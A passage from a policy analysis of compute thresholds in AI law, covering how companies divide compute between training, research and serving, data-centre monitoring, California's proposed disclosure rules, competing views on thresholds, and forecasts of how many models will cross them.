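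The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated how much of it went on final training runs, using each released model's training compute, the likely speed of the chips and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The rest went on work such as experiments, unreleased models and generating training data, some of which would count towards the European threshold.

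The estimates are rough. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. The estimates also measure spending rather than operations. Chips are idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

The split between research and serving users is less consistent. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic moved the other way. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that serving paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. At least 66% went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic said customers wanted more compute than it had, so the low serving share may partly reflect a shortage.

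"Internal use" includes Anthropic's own staff running Claude, which is inference. Such use may be growing quickly across the industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. A large research share therefore doesn't necessarily mean a lot of training.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), outside observers can't tell from power use alone whether a data centre is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and no published study gives a false-positive rate. Software with access to a cloud provider's data on power, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where the operators cooperated.

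### What a shift towards inference changes

OpenAI's figures show that a company's total computing capacity can far exceed what it uses for final training runs. Suppose OpenAI's capacity averaged a million H100-equivalents during 2025 and ran at a quarter of top speed. It would have performed about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP that year. If half of that went to research, and a tenth of the research half went to final training runs, as in 2024, the year's final runs together would have used about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, or a twentieth of the total.

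The ratio of training compute to total capacity does not stay fixed at one to twenty, so outsiders can't track training just by tracking capacity. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, but the final run for GPT-5 probably used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. At Anthropic, total compute spending grew 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, with spending on training, research and internal use growing about fivefold and spending on serving customers 2.3-fold. Anyone who assumed that research grew in line with the total would have overestimated its growth at OpenAI and underestimated it at Anthropic.

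Total capacity may be a better sign of how much AI is in use. It limits how many agents can run at once and how long they can reason, and this limit matters more as models gain from longer reasoning. Capacity seems to be limiting use, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three to four times a year, while demand is growing about ten times. If developers use nearly all their inference capacity, an estimate of capacity also approximates use.

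Chip, data centre and power data can help estimate how much computing is available for AI, but not how capable the models are. The same chips can run many copies of a weak model or fewer copies of a strong one, and small models produce more tokens with the same compute. The estimate would be useful to a government worried about AI's total effect on cyberattacks or employment, but not to one that wants to know whether any model can design a biological weapon.

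### Whether hardware signals lead or lag

Hardware signals appear well before the models they make possible. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) puts the time from the start of construction to operation at between just over one year and about 3.6 years. Colossus 2 was faster, partly because SpaceX began with an existing building. Workers began clearing land next to it in February 2025, the first cluster was running by October, and the site reached its present size in June 2026. A developer then needs months more to pretrain and post-train a model.

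Governments can therefore see roughly how much larger future training runs could be. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than three times the present size of Colossus 2. Such forecasts can be wrong because companies change their plans. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

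The warning also leaves out who will use the capacity. Epoch AI's list names no user for some large sites, and users can change after a site opens. SpaceX's AI division built Colossus 1 for its own models and has since rented the whole site to Anthropic.

Hardware signals are much less useful once a model exists. A developer may need a very large site to train a small model on many trillions of tokens, but anyone who later obtains the parameters can run it on ordinary equipment. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models that can run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Data-centre monitoring can warn that a new level of capability is coming, but it can't track how that capability spreads about a year later.

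### California's proposal for quarterly disclosure

California's governor released recommendations in November 2026 that would fill one of the largest gaps in this evidence. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, says companies would have to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

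None of this is law yet. Legislators return on 7 December, according to CalMatters. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but Wiblin points out that Becerra did not mention the cap when he welcomed the report. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless legislators passed it as an urgent measure or in a special session.

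Outsiders now rely on share-sale documents and press reports, which are often a year late, to learn how a company divides its compute. The calculation for OpenAI above had to combine a 2025 split between research and serving with a 2024 share for final runs. Quarterly reports could replace both assumptions with current figures if their categories were detailed enough to separate final runs from experiments. They would also cover failed experiments and exploratory research, which the compute totals used in law leave out.

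The share for AI doing AI research would be the most informative addition. If AI systems speed up research, methods improve faster and a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated sooner. Regulators could treat a rapid rise in this share as a warning of that before the improved models appeared.

The reports would cover a company's compute as a whole, so they could not replace a total for each model. Wiblin also stresses that the law would need a tight definition of AI research. An agent that writes training code clearly fits, but a model that generates practice problems for its successor is a less obvious case. The state would also have to choose one unit to make companies' reports comparable. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so shares of spending, chip-hours and operations performed would all differ.

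## Compute thresholds as a first filter in law

The legal case for compute thresholds requires only that compute pick out the models worth examining more closely, not that it measure capability accurately. Overtraining does limited harm to that case because it mostly adds weaker models to the group regulators examine. Distillation, inference scaling and better methods do more harm because they leave capable models out of that group. Most proposed fixes reduce one of these errors but either increase the other or mean that regulators find out later which models to examine.

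### The argument and its premises

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as an "initial filter", an easy test that separates the few models that might cause large-scale harm from the many that almost certainly won't. Regulators in other fields also use numbers that don't measure harm to decide what needs closer study. The US Environmental Protection Agency does a full ecological risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks.

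Compute thresholds rest mainly on the premise that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and therefore riskier. This premise combines the correlations between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk. None of these is perfect, and Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk. Overtraining weakens the correlation between compute and loss, but the error is in a known direction, with the filter selecting some models that didn't need examining.

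Overtraining more seriously weakens Heim and Koessler's supporting claim that regulators could infer the parameter count from total compute and would not need to ask for it. They expected developers to choose the best split between parameters and data. But a run of 10^25 FLOP could train 310 billion parameters on 5.3 trillion tokens, or 50 billion parameters on 33 trillion. Under the refit scaling constants, the smaller model would have the same loss as a compute-optimal model trained with about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third as much. To correct for this, a regulator would need the parameter and token counts as well as total compute.

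Another premise is that developers can estimate compute before training. They have to plan large runs because they are expensive. Heim and Koessler put the cost at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, assuming cheap chip rental and counting only the final run. Overtraining hardly affects the ability to estimate compute, since developers choose the number of parameters and tokens in advance, whatever their ratio. Post-training is harder to forecast. Heim and Koessler avoided this problem by counting only pretraining, but that would now leave out much of the compute used to train a model like Grok 4.

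Compute is also easy to measure, even for overtrained models, because the 6ND formula works at any ratio of tokens to parameters. Deciding which operations to count is harder. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard method, but thought the details mattered little while the compute of the largest runs was growing fourfold a year.

Outside checks on training compute are less useful once developers overtrain their models. A cloud company can check the total without seeing the model or its data, but it then can't tell how overtrained the model is.

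Heim and Koessler add that compute tracks cost, so a high threshold spares start-ups and universities. This remains true of overtrained models, but the protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $7 million run of 2024 would cost about $2 million in 2028.

They conclude that crossing a threshold should lead only to notification, evaluation and a few precautions, such as stronger security, which a developer could drop if the model turned out to be harmless. The evaluation results should then determine which lasting safeguards the model needs. The European rules broadly fit this design, since a developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk. If the law works this way, the main drawback of overtraining is that some evaluations will be unnecessary.

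However, careful evaluation can correct the filter's mistakes only for models above the compute threshold. If a dangerous model falls below it, the law may never require the evaluation that would reveal the danger.

### The objections of Hooker and Cohere

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who wrote an essay on their limits in July 2024 while she was head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the model developer Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) gives policymakers advice based on her argument.

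Its central objection is that more compute doesn't reliably produce more capability. Better data, fine-tuning and new designs also matter, and small models often beat much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B.

However, these examples compare parameter counts, while the laws set thresholds for training compute. By the 6ND formula, Llama 3 8B used more than twice as much training compute as GPT-3, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. A small model may beat a large one because it was trained with more compute. The part of the objection about better data and methods still stands. Heim and Koessler accept that these improvements weaken a fixed threshold, but say regulators should update it. They expected the change to be gradual, which now looks optimistic.

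Cohere also objects that capability isn't the same as risk. A model that searches a historical archive poses different dangers from a similar one that summarises hospital notes, and a model trained on toxic text can do harm at any level of compute. The primer compares measuring AI risk by compute to judging electrical danger by wattage, regardless of whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

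Heim and Koessler agree with most of this. They argue that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute. Rules against discrimination should apply to particular uses, such as hiring, and rules on copyright and privacy should apply to every general-purpose model. The remaining disagreement is about priorities, which measuring compute can't settle. Cohere worries that thresholds draw safety staff away from present harms towards hypothetical ones.

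Critics also complained that few models exceeded the thresholds in 2024, so the rules overlooked existing risks. The American threshold was intentionally set that high. Heim and Koessler explain that a threshold above the current frontier covers the models whose abilities are hardest to predict, while one at the frontier, like the European threshold, also lets governments check models already in use. Models built after lawmakers chose the thresholds have exceeded each of them.

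Cohere also pointed out that nobody had said how to count operations for mixtures of experts or for chains of several models, and that models for code or biology need less compute than general language models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines answered much of the counting question, at least for Europe, but the point about biology still stands. Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Heim and Koessler were unsure that it made sense. Specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would apply to many developers, and there is little evidence on how the tools' abilities grow with compute.

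In their reply to Hooker's essay, Heim and Koessler say it raises relevant problems but misdescribes the purpose of compute thresholds. Both sides call compute an imperfect proxy, but Cohere judges it as a measure of risk, while Heim and Koessler judge it as a way to decide which models to examine further.

### Epoch AI's objections

The objections in Epoch AI's 2025 article with Google DeepMind staff are harder to answer because they concern how developers now build models.

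Equal amounts of compute no longer add equal amounts of capability. The small amount of reasoning training behind o1 helped it score 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed the score very little.

Heim and Koessler anticipated part of this. They cited estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute, and suggested setting thresholds about an order of magnitude lower to allow for future improvements. The roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models fits within that allowance but leaves no room for later improvements. Legislators in California and New York kept the 10^26 threshold from the 2023 executive order.

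Epoch AI also objects that compute counts omit much of the work that makes a model capable. Its examples include distillation, generated text and reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers partly credited a reward model for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The developer of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to generate practice environments, including the tools, tasks and marking schemes.

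Lawmakers could count more kinds of compute toward a threshold, as the EU has done with compute used to generate training text. The total would be more complete but not necessarily more informative. Nobody knows how much each kind of compute adds to capability, or how the kinds interact, so the total could combine operations with very different effects.

The remaining objection is that people use models through products, which can add capabilities without additional training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a model a much better coding assistant by giving it access to files and programming tools. In principle, evaluators can account for this at the stage after the filter by testing a model together with its tools, but they would do so only for models above the compute threshold.

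Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute, and it doesn't conclude that governments should abandon compute thresholds. However, it warns that updating the threshold may not be enough. An update would work if pretraining were only becoming more efficient, but the whole training process is changing.

### Which models a threshold misses or wrongly includes

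A threshold can miss a dangerous model or burden a harmless one. The table shows which error each development causes when the threshold stays fixed.

| Development | Effect on the compute total | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Overstates capability at a single attempt | Burdens weaker models |
| Better algorithms and data | Understates capability compared with older models | Misses capable models |
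| Efficient reasoning training | Understates capability | Misses capable models |
| Very large reinforcement learning runs with poor returns | Overstates capability | Burdens weaker models |
| Distillation | Omits most of the teacher's contribution | Misses capable models |
| Longer reasoning and tools | Omits capability added during use | Misses capable systems |
| Growth in everyone's training compute | Accurate, but the frontier has moved on | Burdens models far behind the frontier |
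| Unusually safe or dangerous uses | No effect | Either |

The errors can cancel out for a single model. A heavily overtrained model with excellent post-training may have a training-compute total that matches its capability, but nobody could tell that from the total.

The two errors also differ in seriousness. If crossing the threshold means filing a notice and running tests, wrongly including a model wastes money, while missing one could leave a serious danger unnoticed. This favours a low threshold when the duties are light. Heim and Koessler conclude that heavy duties should apply only above a higher threshold. However, the more models a threshold covers, the less attention a regulator can give to each.

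### How many models will cross the lines

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly the numbers would grow. They assumed that total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, with 40% going to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided the training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

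| Year | Models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Models above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The median forecast is also for 27 models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2028. Many of the 165 models above the European threshold would then have used at most a hundredth of the largest model's training compute.

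Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which fell within its intervals. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Their database covers only notable models, so they expected the medians to be somewhat low.

For 10^26, the medians seem to have been too high. In May 2026, Epoch AI counted three models above that line, which was the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025, and in July Crowell & Moring still wrote of "only a handful". For the forecast to hold, there would need to be at least 12 by the end of December. Some models above the line may have no public compute estimate. But the shortfall may also be real, since GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, and Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26. Developers found ways to improve models without making every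 run larger, and a forecast based on past growth in compute could not account for that.

The public counts of models above 10^25 FLOP are too inconsistent to test the forecast. Kumar and Manning cite an Epoch AI count of about 30 models in April 2025, but the May 2026 count implies only about 18. A cumulative count can't fall, so the two counts must be based on different standards of evidence.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run would cover a much steadier number of models, about 15 new ones a year if it included every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. It would also work well if the whole industry overtrained its models, because their order would stay the same. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which a regulator sets the threshold every three months.

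Setting a relative threshold requires knowing the size of the largest training run. The largest known total is Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put a threshold of one-tenth at 5 × 10^25. If another company had used 10^27 without publishing the figure, the threshold should be twice as high. A relative threshold also rises with the largest run, even if models below it remain just as dangerous. If this year's best models could help somebody make a biological weapon, equally capable models would drop out of scope a few years later, when more people could afford to train them.

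### A lower line for large companies

Anthropic (2026) proposed a different combination in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. The rules would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

Lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 operations would catch efficient models from large developers, including the Claude models that Anthropic says fall below the current threshold. The spending test would catch a well-funded laboratory that has no product yet. California's law has a revenue test but no spending test. According to the California State Assembly, legislators first set the revenue test at $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups, and later raised it to $500 million.

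Any size test can miss a dangerous model trained by a small company. A regulator could accept that risk while frontier training remains very expensive, but the case for accepting it weakens as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, raised the opposite objection. In October he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he argued that a 10^25 threshold would impose costs that small developers could absorb less easily than richer rivals, EconoTimes reports.

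The framework's size test addresses most of this concern. A start-up that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP but earns less than $500 million and spends less than $1 billion on research would have no duties. Even MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed spending far less than $1 billion on research compute. Sacks would be right that the compute test alone will soon exclude few serious developers, and that successful start-ups could grow large enough for the rules to apply. But a company with $500 million in AI revenue is no longer a small developer in the usual sense.

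The bill may differ from the framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early, private draft that puts the framework's ideas into legal form, but the article takes its account of the size test from the framework. Sacks could therefore be objecting to wording that isn't in the published framework.

### Testing capability directly

A capability threshold would apply to any model that reached a given score on tests. It would remove the error from overtraining, because a test score already reflects any capability lost by making a model small. The score would also reflect gains from better methods, post-training and distillation. Cohere suggests covering models that score in the upper percentiles on a regularly updated set of benchmarks, so that the threshold rises as models improve. Anthropic expects that a capability threshold may make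 sense later, as dangerous models take less compute to train.

The main drawback of a capability threshold is that it gives no warning before a training run begins, because nobody can test a model that hasn't been trained. Heim and Koessler also point out that small changes in wording can alter a test result, and that it's hard to prove a model lacks an ability. A poor score may only show that the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. Someone also has to decide which models to test, which still requires a filter that is easy to apply.

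Heim and Koessler want to use compute to select models and capability to decide what happens to them. Committee amendments to SB 53 moved in this direction by requiring developers to put capability thresholds in their safety protocols and disclose when a model exceeds them, according to the California State Assembly.

President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets the director of the National Security Agency choose which models its voluntary scheme covers. If the director relies on benchmark results, the scheme could include a capable model of any size. But developers have no published threshold to check their plans against, and they can decline to submit a model.

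The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a rival blueprint that a frontier developer published the day after the order. Under the blueprint, Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, override the states, and make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the government's main evaluator of frontier models. Unless Congress changed the definition those laws share, this would keep the 10^26 threshold and add government testing for models above it.

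Two other measures fall between compute and capability tests. Pretraining loss would account for overtraining, but it would miss the gains from post-training that separated o3 from GPT-4o. Effective compute, which adjusts for better methods, could include those gains. Heim and Koessler think it promising but advise regulators not to use it yet, because researchers haven't agreed on which performance test to base it on, or at what stage of a model's development to run the test.

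### Regulating the company

A rule could also apply to a developer as a whole, regardless of how much compute any one model used. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues against using models as the trigger because powerful systems combine several models with other software, their abilities depend partly on the compute used to run them, and rules based on a model's features may quickly go out of date. Epoch AI also suggests regulating organisations, to avoid disputes over what counts as training compute.

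Under company-level rules, overtraining a model would not affect who is covered. The rules could also cover unreleased models, experiments and AI systems that a company uses only internally. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and a company-level duty could apply at that stage without anyone first calculating each model's total compute.

Rules based on company size would miss a small company with an unusually capable model, and could burden a large one whose AI work is harmless. They also wouldn't help a regulator decide which of a company's many models to examine. Anthropic's framework keeps a compute test alongside its size test, which partly solves this.

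### Revising the number

Regular revision would keep a compute threshold simple while accounting for efficiency gains. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a fixed threshold will miss efficient new models and keep flagging inefficient old ones. It assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, or grows about 1.7-fold a year, which is slower than most of the estimates from released models.

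Higher estimates of how quickly training methods improve make thresholds much harder to revise. If methods become 20 to 1,000 times as efficient over three years, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to between 5 × 10^23 and 10^22 FLOP to mark the same capability. The lower figure is a tenth of the threshold at which Europe's basic duties begin, and it would cover a very large number of developers, most of them far from the frontier.

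Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a threshold. Regulators may learn that models they had worried about are safe, defences may improve, and cheaper computing may push too many small developers over the threshold. They recommend reviewing the number at least every few months, but no formula can determine whether it should go up or down.

Laws differ in how their thresholds can be revised. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. California legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered and replaced it with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to the California State Assembly. Changing the definition would then require a new law, which protects developers from sudden changes but could leave an outdated threshold in place for years.

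*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53 (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026; lead writer Scott Singer), lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence, with companies disclosing how they manage risks and the state checking what they say. On that view, a narrow scope has a drawback even if no disaster follows, because the state learns nothing from the developers it leaves out. The report also urges California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research, none of which requires a different compute threshold.

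### Counting inference

Adding inference to a model's total compute would address the most obvious omission, but the total would be a poor guide to capability because it would keep rising with use. Llama 3 8B would pass 10^25 FLOP once it had processed about 580 trillion tokens for users, without becoming any more capable, while a much stronger model that few people used could stay below the threshold. The total would also lack one of the main advantages of training compute, which is that developers can calculate it before release.

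Evaluators could partly address the problem by testing each model at several levels of inference, including very high ones, and reporting the level with each score. This would show what longer reasoning adds, but it would make testing more expensive and would still cover only the models that someone chose to test.

The disclosure rule that California's governor has proposed would instead apply to a company as a whole and cover one kind of inference, the computing used to automate AI development. Regulators would not learn from it what a particular model can do when a user lets it reason for longer.
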